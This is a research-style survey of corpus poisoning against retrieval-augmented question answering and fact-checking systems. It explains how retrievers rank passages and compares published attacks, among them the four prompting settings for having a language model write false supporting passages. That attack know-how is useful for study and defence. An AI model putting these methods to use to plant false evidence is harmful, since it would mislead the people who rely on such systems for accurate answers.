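# Poisoning retrieval-augmented question answering with LLM-generated misinformation: how the attack settings differ in threat model

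## What does it mean to poison a question-answering system that retrieves its evidence?

Retrieval-augmented question answering works in two steps. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and a language model writes an answer from those passages. Older papers call the task open-domain question answering. Search engines that show a written answer above their links work this way, as do company chatbots that answer from internal files. The method gives a model access to facts newer than its training data and usually reduces the number of facts it invents. It also lets anyone who can add text to the collection influence the answers.

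Poisoning such a system means planting false or manipulative passages among its documents to change its answers. People can write these passages by hand, but language models have made them very cheap to produce. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (Pan et al., 2023) estimated that a 200-word fake document cost between one and four cents in fees for OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

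### From documents to an answer

The document collection is called the corpus. Before any question arrives, the operator cuts the documents into passages, the units that the system searches. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each.

For each question, a component called the retriever scores the passages for relevance and returns the k highest. The operator chooses k. The reader is the model that receives the question and these k passages and produces the answer. Pan and colleagues passed 100 passages to one reader and only 10 to another, which could not take a longer input. Karpukhin and colleagues' reader copied a span of words from a passage, while current readers compose their own sentence under a standing instruction from the operator. The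 instruction in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tells the model to answer briefly from the passages, and to reply that it does not know if they don't contain the answer.

The reader receives only the top k passages retrieved from the corpus, so a poisoned passage must rank high enough to be retrieved and then influence the reader's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) builds its attack around these two conditions.

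### How a retriever ranks passages

The older family of retrievers matches keywords, and its standard formula is BM25. As *Complementing Lexical Retrieval with Semantic Residual Embedding* (2020) writes it out, the score of a passage d for a question q is a sum over the words t that both contain:

score(q, d) = Σ w(t) × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / l))

Here w(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the length of the passage, and l is the average passage length in the corpus. The operator can tune the constants k₁ and b (k₁ is unrelated to the k in "top k"). Each repetition of a word adds less to the passage's score than the one before. With k₁ at 0.9, the value that Karpukhin and colleagues used, and a passage of average length, one occurrence of a word contributes 53 percent of its full weight and ten occurrences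 contribute 92 percent.

Dense retrieval is meant to compare meanings. One neural network turns the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding vector, and another does the same for each passage. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors. The networks are trained on questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, so that the relevant pairs score higher. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings and a passage that calls Sauron a villain. A dense system can connect the two, which a keyword system has trouble doing.

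On Natural Questions, a test set of real Google queries, a dense retriever put a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4 percent of questions, compared with 59.1 percent for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, another test set, with 68.8 percent compared with 63.2, probably because the people who wrote those questions could see the passage and reused its words. Many systems now run both methods and merge the results, which *Hierarchical BM25* (2026) describes as standard practice.

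Neither BM25 nor a dense retriever scores passages by whether they are true. BM25 scores a passage by the query words it contains. A dense retriever is trained on passages labelled as relevant, and where a dataset had no such labels, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer. Requiring the answer to appear is the closest this training comes to checking correctness, and it relies on a corpus the researchers already trusted. Under both methods, a false statement therefore matches a query very well if it is about the right subject and uses the right words.

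*BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) measures this for business documents, using a test collection that includes traps, which resemble the right evidence but are factually wrong. In an audit of 90 questions, dense retrieval of ten passages per question returned 57 of 431 confirmed items and 115 traps. BM25 did better on that benchmark because the questions contained precise terms that favour exact matching. That advantage offers little protection against a deliberate attacker who knows the question and can copy its terms.

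### A small invented example

This example uses an invented lighthouse and the question "In what year did the Tarn Head lighthouse open?" The correct answer is 1887. The corpus has five passages, one of which, E, is false. A toy keyword retriever gives a passage one point for each of the words *year*, *Tarn*, *Head*, *lighthouse* and *open* (or *opened*) it contains.

| Passage | Text (all invented) | Score |
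|---|---|---|
| A | The Tarn Head lighthouse opened in 1887, after four winters of building. | 4 |
| B | The lamp at Tarn Head first shone in 1887. | 2 |
| C | The lighthouse at Tarn Head is 31 metres tall. | 3 |
| D | Ferries leave Tarn harbour twice a day in summer. | 1 |
| E | The Tarn Head lighthouse opened in the year 1902. | 5 |

Suppose k is 3. Without E in the corpus, the reader receives A, C and B. Two of them give 1887 and the third gives no other date, so the reader answers 1887. With E in the corpus, the reader receives E, A and C. E adds a false date and displaces B, one of the two passages that supported the true one. If the reader relies on the top-ranked passage, it answers 1902 and the attack succeeds, even though four of the five passages in the corpus are accurate and the reader received the best of them.

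A different reader might have kept 1887 as its answer or replied that it did not know. A dense retriever would probably have ranked B higher, because a lamp first shining is close in meaning to a lighthouse opening, but it would have had no basis for ranking E lower.

### False by accident and false by design

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces without being asked for one, and it becomes misinformation when someone publishes it.

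All of these can end up in a corpus and have the same effect there. Pan and colleagues compared four ways of prompting a language model for false passages. One of their examples is a question about the lowest COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness that would have satisfied Dr Anthony Fauci in June 2020. The accepted answers are 70 percent or 70 to 75 percent, and the planned false answer was 50 percent. When they gave the model the false answer and asked for a passage supporting it, the model wrote one. When they asked only for a background passage on the question, the model also wrote that 50 percent would satisfy him. Retrieval doesn't depend on why a passage was written. Motive does matter for describing an attacker, because a person who publishes a hallucination by accident isn't trying to make the system give a particular answer.

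### Planted claims, planted instructions and poisoned training

Corpus poisoning is easy to confuse with training-data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from and so damages its parameters. Zou and colleagues point out that training-data poisoning is hard to carry out against a retriever or reader that a large company has trained and released. Corpus poisoning changes neither model. It can take effect once the operator indexes the new passage, and deleting the passage removes it.

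Prompt injection plants an instruction in a passage, whereas corpus poisoning plants a claim. The instruction tells the reader to give a certain answer whenever a certain question comes up, and the attack succeeds if the reader follows it instead of treating the passage as evidence. A planted claim can succeed even when the reader correctly treats the passage as evidence. Zou and colleagues also argue that injected instructions are easier to spot, citing detectors that caught them with few false alarms. That judgment dates from early 2024 and concerns the injections known then, but the underlying contrast is reasonable, since an order is more noticeable in an encyclopedia than a wrong date.

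The line between poisoning and prompt injection is blurred in practice, because an attacker can plant an instruction in the corpus. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, classifies attacks by whether the planted document serves as misleading evidence, serves as an instruction, or takes effect only when a trigger appears. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies them by where the attacker first acts. Of the 64 attack papers it counts, it places 42 under poisoning before retrieval and one under instructions in retrieved text, but several of the 42 plant commands. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) also includes two prompt-injection methods among its poisoning attacks. A high success rate reported for poisoning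 may therefore come from a planted command, in which case it is little evidence of how well false claims work.

### What the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend

A threat model describes the attacker that a study assumes. Security papers usually divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. Capabilities cover both the attacker's access and the resources the attack requires. It helps to separate these, which gives four parts: goals, knowledge, access and resources.

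An attacker often wants the system to give a particular false answer, the target answer, to a particular question, the target question. Zou and colleagues use the example of a system that names Tim Cook when someone asks who runs OpenAI. Other attackers want the system to refuse to answer. Zhang and colleagues sort 13 attacks into those that force a chosen answer, those that make the system refuse a given question, and those that make it refuse any question containing a trigger word. An attacker may also simply want the system to be wrong often.

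An attacker may know any of five things: the target question, its true answer, the corpus, the retriever and the reader. All seven attacks in that benchmark that aim at a chosen answer assume that the attacker knows the question, and none assumes access to the reader's parameters. Papers focus less on whether the attacker knows the true answer, but some attacks require it. For example, one of the attacks in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) writes the correct answer into the poisoned passage alongside the false one.

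Access to a component is usually called "white-box" if the attacker can see its internal parameters and "black-box" if not. Papers disagree about whether a black-box attacker can send queries. Zou and colleagues define one who can't inspect or query the retriever, and can't query the reader either. In Tran and colleagues' survey, a black-box attacker can send queries and observe what comes back. That attacker can test a draft passage and revise it, while Zou and colleagues' attacker has to plant passages without testing them on the system. A black-box attacker may still have other knowledge. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes its setting as black-box with respect to the victim's components and "not as knowledge-free", since the attacker knows the questions in advance and uses their own language model to write and check the documents.

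Access can mean adding passages, editing or deleting existing ones, and querying the system. Most of the attacks here require only adding passages. Zou and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, including malicious edits to Wikipedia, websites set up for a crawler to collect, and an insider at a company. For Wikipedia, they cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5 percent of its documents. Apart from that estimate, these experiments assume access without testing it. *ToxicRAG* acknowledges that its attacker appends one document per question to a corpus the researchers control, and that its evaluation does not establish whether a real deployment would allow this.

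The attacker's resources are the number of poisoned passages and the cost of producing them. Zou and colleagues plant five passages per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 texts, or about two in a million. It is more useful to compare the number of poisoned passages with k, the number of passages the system retrieves, than with the size of the corpus. If the system retrieves five passages, five poisoned ones can fill everything the reader gets, while a single poisoned passage has to prevail against four others.

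### Measuring whether an attack worked

Exact match is the share of questions for which the system's answer is identical to a reference answer, after minor tidying of the text. Attack success rate is the share of target questions for which the system gives the target answer (or, where the aim is refusal, refuses). For M target questions Qᵢ with target answers Rᵢ, Zou and colleagues define the attacker's task as making this quantity as large as possible:

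(1 / M) × Σ [answer to Qᵢ from the poisoned corpus = Rᵢ]

The bracket counts 1 when the equality holds and 0 when it does not.

Retrieval F1 measures the earlier step of getting the poisoned passages to the reader. It combines precision, the share of the top k that is poisoned, with recall, the share of planted passages that appear in the top k: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the lighthouse example, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5, the highest possible value with one false passage and k = 3. With k = 5, the maximum is 0.33, so an attack can succeed completely even when F1 is low.

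Exact match often falls without an equal rise in attack success rate. In the vaccine example, the attacker wants the system to answer "50 percent". If the system correctly answered "70 percent" before the poisoning, it might afterwards answer "50 percent", "60 percent" or "I don't know". Exact match falls by the same amount in all three cases, but the attack succeeds only in the first.

Zhang and colleagues ran the black-box version of PoisonedRAG on a variant of Natural Questions to which they had added extra passages with the correct answers. A language model judged 65 percent of the responses correct, while 11 percent gave the attacker's answer and 24 percent gave neither. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure might assume that the attack succeeded 35 percent of the time, about three times the true rate.

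Some of those errors may be unrelated to the attack, since these systems also fail on clean documents. The best of the four systems that Pan and colleagues tested on Natural Questions reached an exact match of 49.73 percent before they planted any misinformation. They also used exact match to score answers from the poisoned corpora, which measures how much accuracy the systems lost but not how often they gave the attacker's answer.

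## How was false evidence generated before instruction-following language models?

An instruction-following model such as text-davinci-003 writes a false passage when asked. Earlier language models could continue a text or fill a gap in it, but they followed instructions poorly, so researchers had to control the content of false evidence in other ways. The simplest method didn't use a language model to write the evidence.

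### Swapping the answer in a real passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of that answer with something else. A passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 became one about war on Taiwan. Their software identified answers that were people, dates, numbers, organisations or places. In the main version, it drew the substitute at random from answers of the same type. The researchers judged 84 percent of the altered passages grammatical, compared with 98 percent of the originals.

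"Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering" tested whether a reader relies on the passage it receives or on what it memorised in training, and did not simulate an attacker. It therefore skipped retrieval, gave the reader only a passage in which the answer had been replaced, and counted only questions the reader had answered correctly from the original passage. The memorisation ratio is p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of answers that stay with the original and p_s is the share that adopt the substitute.

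A reader trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the memorised answer in up to 20 percent of cases. Many answers matched neither. For example, when the altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (the crazy chicken), the reader answered "the oiled bird". Larger readers memorised more. On questions close to the training data, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15 percent for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion.

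Longpre and colleagues also tried absurd swaps, such as a name where a number belonged, and the reader kept its memorised answer at least 83 percent of the time on familiar questions. They suggested that readers may be partly robust to poisoning with obviously false answers. This offers limited protection, because an attacker would choose a believable answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) points out that even same-type swaps could be silly, such as replacing a football team with "Heartbreak Hotel", and concludes that plausibility affects readers' answers even when they mostly copy from the passage. Some later tests use written evidence instead of swaps. For example, ChatGPT wrote the contradicting passages in the dataset behind *Towards Context-Robust LLMs* (2025).

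Training on swapped passages cut the memorisation ratio from 27.1 to 1.9 percent on test questions with familiar answers. This helps when the corpus is newer than the model. *Context-DPO* (2024) also uses counterfactual passages to make models follow their context. But a reader model trained to rely on its passages will probably rely on poisoned ones too.

### Placing fake copies beside the original

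In those experiments, the altered passage did not compete with any others. *CONTRAQA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) kept the real paragraph and put fake versions next to it, four for each of 10,026 Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. A later version of the paper is called *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, and its first author, Liangming Pan, also co-authored the 2023 comparison of generation settings.

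Crowd workers wrote one of the four. They had to change key facts in several places and rewrite at least half of one sentence. They earned a dollar per paragraph, each of which took about five minutes. A program called BART-FG wrote the other three. It splits a sentence into grammatical phrases, hides one at random, and has the language model BART fill the gap with a different phrase. It then repeats this on the altered sentence, so that later changes can fit earlier ones. For example, after changing "Santa Clara" to "Atlanta", it may change "California" to "Georgia".

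RoBERTa-large, the best of four readers, scored an exact match of 87.25 percent with the real paragraph alone and 61.34 percent with the four fakes added. Adding four unrelated paragraphs instead lowered the score only to 80.01 percent, so most of the drop came from the contradictions rather than the extra text.

People wrote more effective fakes than the program did. A single human-written copy lowered exact match to 72.02 percent, while a single BART-FG copy lowered it to 77.51 percent at the program's most aggressive setting, which changed more than twice as much of the text. Workers made small edits that required understanding the paragraph, such as changing "every day" to "every day but Sunday". A third method gave GPT-2 the first fifth of the paragraph to continue, but the output drifted off topic and did little more harm than unrelated text. Two BART-FG copies lowered exact match to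 72.20 percent, about as much as one human copy, and the program can produce extra copies with little effort.

Neither the workers nor BART-FG targeted a specific question or answer. Many edits therefore left unchanged the fact needed to answer a given question, and the results measure lost accuracy rather than control over the answer. The fakes also went directly to the reader model, so the experiment did not test whether a retriever would have found them.

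### Writing articles to support a false claim

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) gave the writer model a specific falsehood to support. They attacked fact-checking systems, which work much like retrieval-augmented question answering but start from a claim instead of a question. These systems retrieve documents, pick out the most relevant sentences (usually five), and label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The main test set, FEVER, has 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia.

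In an attack called Adversarial Addition, Du and colleagues used GROVER, a model that an earlier team had trained to write news articles from a headline and the name of a website. They gave it the claim as the headline and Wikipedia as the website, and generated ten articles per claim. In Adversarial Modification, they used a paraphrasing model called PEGASUS to reword the claim, then inserted the resulting sentence into existing articles relevant to the claim. As a baseline, they also inserted versions of the claim with names, numbers or key words changed.

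The table shows accuracy in percent for three systems, using only claims whose correct label was "refuted" or "not enough information".

| Evidence available | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia alone | 73.05 | 70.76 | 75.92 |
| One GROVER sentence retrieved per claim | 34.80 | 34.08 | 60.93 |
| All GROVER articles added | 28.59 | 29.02 | 51.86 |
| GROVER articles only | 21.18 | 23.43 | 29.05 |
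| Claim with key words changed, inserted | 53.83 | 42.82 | 60.93 |
| Paraphrased claim, inserted | 32.62 | 37.22 | 52.72 |
| Exact claim, inserted | 4.78 | 11.90 | 25.17 |

One poisoned sentence caused most of the loss in accuracy, including 38 of the 44 points CorefBERT lost when all the articles were available. Most of the verdicts that changed after the articles were added became "supported", as the attacker wanted, so the fall in accuracy is a fair measure of the attack's success here. The researchers also checked whether the attack worked only by displacing useful evidence. When they replaced the poisoned sentences with random Wikipedia sentences, KGAT's loss on refuted claims shrank from 30.05 points to 6.63.

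Accuracy fell most on claims without refuting evidence. CorefBERT's accuracy fell from 74.03 to 39.63 percent on refuted claims and from 72.07 to 17.54 percent on claims with not enough information. The share of poisoned sentences was about the same for both groups, but nothing in the corpus contradicted the false articles in the second group. Du and colleagues connect this to data voids, topics on which little reliable material exists.

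MLA held up best, largely because of its retriever, which selects its sentences. The accuracy of MLA's verifier on refuted claims dropped from 71.84 to 23.42 percent when it used the sentences KGAT's retriever chose. KGAT's verifier improved from 42.45 to 49.89 percent with MLA's retriever.

### Why ordinary web text did less harm

For comparison, Du and colleagues replaced the GROVER articles with 74 million English-language news documents, collected through the media archive MediaCloud, that shared keywords with the claims. CorefBERT's accuracy stayed at 70.44 percent and KGAT's at 67.10 percent.

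Retrieval explains much of this. The system retrieved a MediaCloud document for 99 percent of claims and a GROVER document for 87 percent, but it retrieved a MediaCloud sentence for only 17 percent and a GROVER sentence for 65 percent. The sentence retriever looks for close matches to the claim, and GROVER had generated its articles with the claim as their headline. For the false claim that the wrestling event Starrcade began in 1988, GROVER generated a sentence about Starrcade running from 1988 to 2003, while MediaCloud supplied one about a wrestler's winning streak ending there in 1998. The MediaCloud news text also did less harm when it filled every retrieved slot, presumably because it seldom supported the claim.

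Du and colleagues' comparison doesn't really establish their conclusion that synthetic disinformation misleads these systems more than human-written falsehoods do. The news writers were not trying to prove FEVER's claims, which few people would bother to dispute online, as the researchers note. In ContraQA, where people and a program altered the same paragraphs, the people's versions were more misleading. The MediaCloud result does show the value of writing for a particular claim. Ordinary web text can still be contradictory on questions people care about. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that Google Search can return conflicting passages for up to 25 percent of unambiguous questions.

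### Limits of the claim-based attack

The FEVER experiments gave the attacker some help. The attacker knew the exact wording of the claim. For about 20 percent of claims, GROVER copied that wording into its article, and the systems got those claims wrong more often. FEVER systems also find documents through Wikipedia's search interface, which did not include the fake articles. The researchers therefore simulated this step by counting a fake article as found if its keywords led to the same Wikipedia pages as the claim's keywords.

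SciFact, a set of scientific claims, avoids this second problem because the systems tested on it rank abstracts by their text. GROVER's output looked little like a scientific abstract, but the systems still retrieved it. The VeriSci system's score on one measure of abstract labelling fell from 51.03 to 25.57. On CovidFact, a set of claims about COVID-19, accuracy on false claims fell from 83.8 to 69.4 percent.

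The attack also failed against true claims. GROVER needs a counterclaim as its headline to undermine a true claim, and Du and colleagues wrote 100 of these by hand. Accuracy rose from 92 to 93 percent. GROVER could write fluently about a subject without supporting the counterclaim. Given the headline that the singer Bessie Smith could not sing, it wrote about a kindergarten teacher of that name who was about to perform at a football game.

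### Planting false evidence and camouflaging true evidence

In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) distinguish planting, which introduces evidence for a false claim, from camouflaging, which hides the evidence needed to judge a claim. A successful planting attack makes the system accept a false claim, while camouflaging mostly makes it report that it lacks information. Both have precedents in manual edits to Wikipedia. In one case, an editor changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". In others, editors removed mentions of political scandals.

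They built two new planting attacks. The first takes a real sentence, hides the words most important to the claim, and has a language model fill the gaps to agree with the claim. For example, it changes Telemundo from a Spanish-language network to an English-language one. The second fine-tunes GPT-2 to write supporting sentences from scratch. No training set paired false claims with convincing support, so they trained both models on true claims and real evidence, then gave them false claims when generating evidence. They generated many candidates and kept those that the attacker's own fact-checking model rated as most supportive.

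With this filter, rewriting lowered KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2 to 38.4 percent, and generation lowered it to 42.0. Du and colleagues had reached about the same level with ten articles per claim, whereas these attacks added at most two sentences. Du and colleagues' articles were still more effective on claims labeled "not enough information". The new attacks worked equally well after the researchers reworded the claims, which partly reduces the concern about exact wording, although the rewordings kept every name.

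To camouflage evidence, the attacker can swap words, insert invisible characters that break up the text for a machine, or paraphrase a sentence so that it omits the crucial detail. Paraphrasing in this way adds nothing false. It requires an ordinary paraphrasing model and the attacker's own retriever, which is used to select the version that ranks lowest for the claim.

None of the attacks requires the parameters of the victim's verifier. The main experiments gave the attacker the victim's retriever, but a separately trained copy worked almost as well. With invisible characters, accuracy on true claims was 39.6 percent using the victim's retriever and 40.6 percent using the copy. The attacks that train their own models also worked nearly as well with a tenth of the training data.

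Even so, planting had limited success against true claims. In one case, three planted sentences named Columbia Pictures as the company that released *Soul Food*, and KGAT still supported the claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released it. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that verifiers look for any sentence that agrees with the claim and ignore those that don't. This would also explain why a single planted sentence can make them accept a false claim. This weakness may not fully carry over to question answering, since a question such as "Who released *Soul Food*?" names neither company.

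### Adding a document or changing one

Planting and camouflaging require different access to the corpus. Abdelnabi and Fritz ran the same attacks twice, once replacing the original sentences with altered ones and once adding the altered sentences alongside the originals. The table gives KGAT's accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Claims | No attack | Replace | Add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | True | 89.0 | 39.7 | 88.3 |
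| Word swaps | True | 89.0 | 50.7 | 88.8 |
| Paraphrase omitting the detail | True | 89.0 | 51.0 | 88.8 |
| Rewriting to agree with the claim (unfiltered) | False | 71.2 | 49.2 | 51.2 |

Camouflage fails if the original remains, because the system simply retrieves it. Planting loses only two points of its effect.

An attacker who adds documents must publish them somewhere the operator will index. This can be the attacker's own site, but any genuine evidence stays in the corpus and competes with the added documents.

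An attacker who edits an existing document needs write access to it, and other people usually watch it for changes, but the false text then appears under a trusted title on a page the system already retrieves. Hiding a fact is even harder because the attacker has to change every document that states it and keep anyone from restoring the text.

The word "modification" can obscure whether an attack adds text or replaces it. Du and colleagues' Adversarial Modification appends a sentence to a real article and deletes nothing, and Abdelnabi and Fritz would count appending to another page as adding. The fakes in ContraQA are edited paragraphs, but they are also added alongside the originals. Longpre and colleagues' swaps and Abdelnabi and Fritz's camouflage assume that the altered text replaces the original, and the swaps also assume that the reader receives no other passage.

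## How do the four ways of generating false passages work, and what does each assume about the attacker?

Earlier researchers used a separate program for each kind of false evidence, such as BART-FG for altered paragraphs and GROVER for whole articles. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues used text-davinci-003 for every kind and changed only the prompt. They chose it because fake articles from earlier models sometimes contained grammatical or commonsense errors that made them less deceptive to people.

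Each prompt combines an instruction, which controls the kind of text, including its length and style, with a target text, which gives the subject. Pan and colleagues compared four combinations, which they called GenRead, CtrlGen, Revise and Reit. In their example, the Fauci vaccine question, 70 percent is a correct answer and 50 percent is the false one.

### GenRead: the question alone

In GenRead, the writer model receives only the question and an instruction to write a background document that helps answer it. The prompt includes no instruction to write anything false, so any false statement in the output is a hallucination.

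For the Fauci question, the model wrote that his minimum was 50 percent, that this was realistic because many vaccines had reached that level, and that 70 to 75 percent would be ideal. The passage contains the correct figure but misstates what it represents, so a reader model could take either number from it.

The name comes from *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the method to improve question answering. In its "generate-then-read" system, a language model writes a background document for the question instead of searching a corpus, and then the same model or a smaller trained reader answers from that document. Pan and colleagues later used the paper's suggested instruction almost word for word.

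The method often worked. On Natural Questions, text-davinci-002 reached an exact match score of 20.9 percent when it answered directly and 28.0 percent when it first wrote a document and read it. It reached 28.8 percent with documents from Google. Yu and colleagues suggest that writing a document makes it easier for the model to use what it has memorised, because the task resembles its original training.

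They also found that readers did better with generated documents than with retrieved ones even when both contained the correct answer. In one of their examples, the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god. The retrieved passage mentions a sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, so the reader has to infer the answer, while the generated one states that Zeus was the patron god of Olympia. A false passage written for a particular question has the same advantage over a real document that mentions the fact in passing.

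With a trained reader model and ten documents per question, generated documents scored 45.6 percent on Natural Questions, compared with 50.1 percent for passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to questions whose answers change over time, and they warn that generated documents may contain hallucinations and outdated information. In their system, a wrong document affects only the answer to the question it was generated for. Pan and colleagues instead put the generated document into the corpus, where it can affect anyone who later asks a related question.

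### CtrlGen: the question and a chosen false answer

In CtrlGen, the attacker adds the false answer to the prompt and asks the model for a background document supporting it. Pan and colleagues intended this to simulate propaganda, in which someone has already decided on a claim and wants an article to back it. Their example is a fake news report that Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election.

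In the Fauci example, the output reads like an ordinary news summary. It identifies him as director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and reports that he hoped for a vaccine at least 50 percent effective. It also adds a reason that was not in the prompt, which is that he had assessed data from the trials then under way. The excerpt in the paper doesn't mention 70 percent.

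GROVER had also written articles around a given falsehood, but it could drift from the claim, as it did with Bessie Smith. An attacker can explicitly ask an instruction-following model to support the claim, which makes drift less likely but doesn't rule it out. Pan and colleagues report no check that each passage supported its false answer. A later paper, *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025), used a second model to test whether each generated text supported its claim, and compared that model's judgments with human labels on 500 examples.

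### Revise: a real article with the answer changed

In Revise, the attacker gives the writer model the question, the false answer, and a real passage relevant to the question. The attacker instructs the model to change as few details as possible while making the passage support the false answer.

The Fauci example starts from a real news report that Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had a 98 percent success rate in boosting the immune system in early trials. In the revised version, the rate is 50 percent, and the vaccine has achieved the minimum effectiveness Fauci hoped for, also 50 percent.

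The model didn't need to change 98 to 50. The 98 percent described an immune response in a trial and had no bearing on what would satisfy Fauci, so the model falsified a second fact that the attacker hadn't asked it to change. The revised passage could therefore also mislead someone who asks about the trial. It keeps the company name, the day of the announcement and the style of a news report, which provide a realistic setting with little effort.

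Despite its name, Revise leaves the original article in place. Pan and colleagues added the altered copy to the corpus as a new document.

### Reit: the claim restated for a machine

In Reit, short for reiterate, the writer model gets the question and the false answer and rephrases the answer in ten ways instead of writing an article.

For the Fauci question, the result is a numbered list of sentences, each stating that his minimum was 50 percent, with no background or reasons. One sentence calls the figure "satisfactory for Dr Anthony Fauci's hopes", an awkward phrase that follows the question's wording. Others use "efficacy rate" for "effectiveness" or "no less than" for "minimum".

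Pan and colleagues designed Reit for attackers who care only about the system's output and don't need the passage to look authentic to a person. The listed sentences repeat the question's terms, which helps a retriever match them, and repeatedly give the reader model the same answer. The sentences in the example average about 20 words, so a 100-word passage holds roughly five. The varied wording might also help if a user phrased the question differently, but the experiment didn't test this because the system received the same question as the writer model.

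### Where the false answers came from

CtrlGen, Revise and Reit all require a false answer before the language model can generate a passage. Pan and colleagues also used a language model to produce these answers. They gave it the question and its reference answers and asked for an answer that was false, plausible and usually shorter than five words. They did this five times per question and picked one at random from the candidates that matched no reference answer.

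The procedure used the true answers, even though the writer model didn't need them to produce the passages. Showing the model the true answers helps it choose a false answer of the same kind, such as a different percentage, and avoids the absurd substitutions that weakened some earlier entity-swapping experiments. The researchers could also use the true answers to discard candidates that happened to be correct, although a correct answer in unfamiliar wording could still pass if they compared only the text.

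A real attacker would usually start from the claim they want to spread. They may not know the true answer, and their claim may be much less plausible than the ones a model picks to resemble the truth. Results for claims like "50 percent" may not apply to the false election report, since many real documents contradict it and a reader model has probably memorised the correct result.

*RAG Safety* (2025) studies systems that retrieve from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked pairs of entities. Here the attacker no longer knows the true answer to any question, but has much greater access to the data and can inspect and modify the graph.

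### What each setting assumes

Pan and colleagues classify the settings along three dimensions. A setting is malicious if it deliberately elicits misinformation, resourceful if it requires something that regular users lack, such as a real article, and customised if it tailors the text to its audience, in this case machines. The first three rows of the table show their classification, and the other rows are based on their prompts and description of the experiment.

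| | GenRead | CtrlGen | Revise | Reit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resourceful | No | No | Yes | No |
| Customised | No | No | No | Yes |
| Exact question | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| False answer | None chosen | Chosen in advance | Chosen in advance | Chosen in advance |
| True answer | Not used | Used to select the false answer | Used to select the false answer | Used to select the false answer |
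| Knowledge of the system | None | None | None | That a machine will read the text |
| Intended audience | The person asking | People | People | Machines |

How well the "resourceful" label fits depends on the corpus. Anyone with a web browser can find a news report about a vaccine trial, so Revise requires little more than CtrlGen when the system searches Wikipedia or public news. If the system searches a company's internal files, a relevant document may be hard to obtain, so the label fits better. Tran and colleagues describe a realistic attacker as one who can insert documents but cannot read the database, and such an attacker could use Revise only with an article from another source.

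Pan and colleagues write that an attacker using Reit needs modest knowledge of the targeted system. The prompt contains no technical information, and the attacker only has to know that software will read the passage. None of the four settings involves sending the system test queries or using the parameters of the retriever or reader, so the three deliberate ones are black-box in Zou and colleagues' sense.

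The writer model, text-davinci-003, was also one of the two readers. *RAG Safety* argues that an attacker may use the same language model as the victim without breaking the black-box assumption, provided they don't interact with the deployed system. That is reasonable for a model that anyone can rent. But the overlap complicates the GenRead results for that reader, because a hallucinated passage might contain an error that the same model would have made without the passage.

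### Why GenRead has no attacker

Pan and colleagues introduce all four settings as strategies a malicious actor might use, but they later describe GenRead as mirroring accidental misinformation and don't mark it as malicious in their classification. The second description fits the method better.

GenRead has no target answer, so an attack success rate for it would be undefined. The person writing the prompt wants a correct document and may well get one. An attacker would gain little from this approach, since every correct passage would add support for the true answer. For the Fauci question, the model produced 50 percent, the same figure as the planned false answer. This doesn't show that GenRead can deliver a chosen claim, because the planned answer also came from a language model, and 50 percent may be an error that such models tend to make on this question.

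GenRead is better understood as a model of pollution. Someone asks a chatbot a question and publishes the output without checking it, and a crawler later collects the page. That person knows the exact question because they asked it, but the experiment also assumes that a later user asks the identical question, and that someone has published a generated document for every question in the test. Real pollution would be patchier, with many generated pages on popular subjects and few on others.

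Someone who sincerely believes that Fauci would have accepted 50 percent could also enter the CtrlGen prompt and publish the result in good faith. The passage would be the same as a propagandist's, so the "malicious" label describes the scenario Pan and colleagues had in mind more than the text or the prompt.

### What all four settings take for granted

All the settings use the exact wording of the test question. This is a substantial assumption about the attacker, though Pan and colleagues, unlike *ToxicRAG*, do not present it as one.

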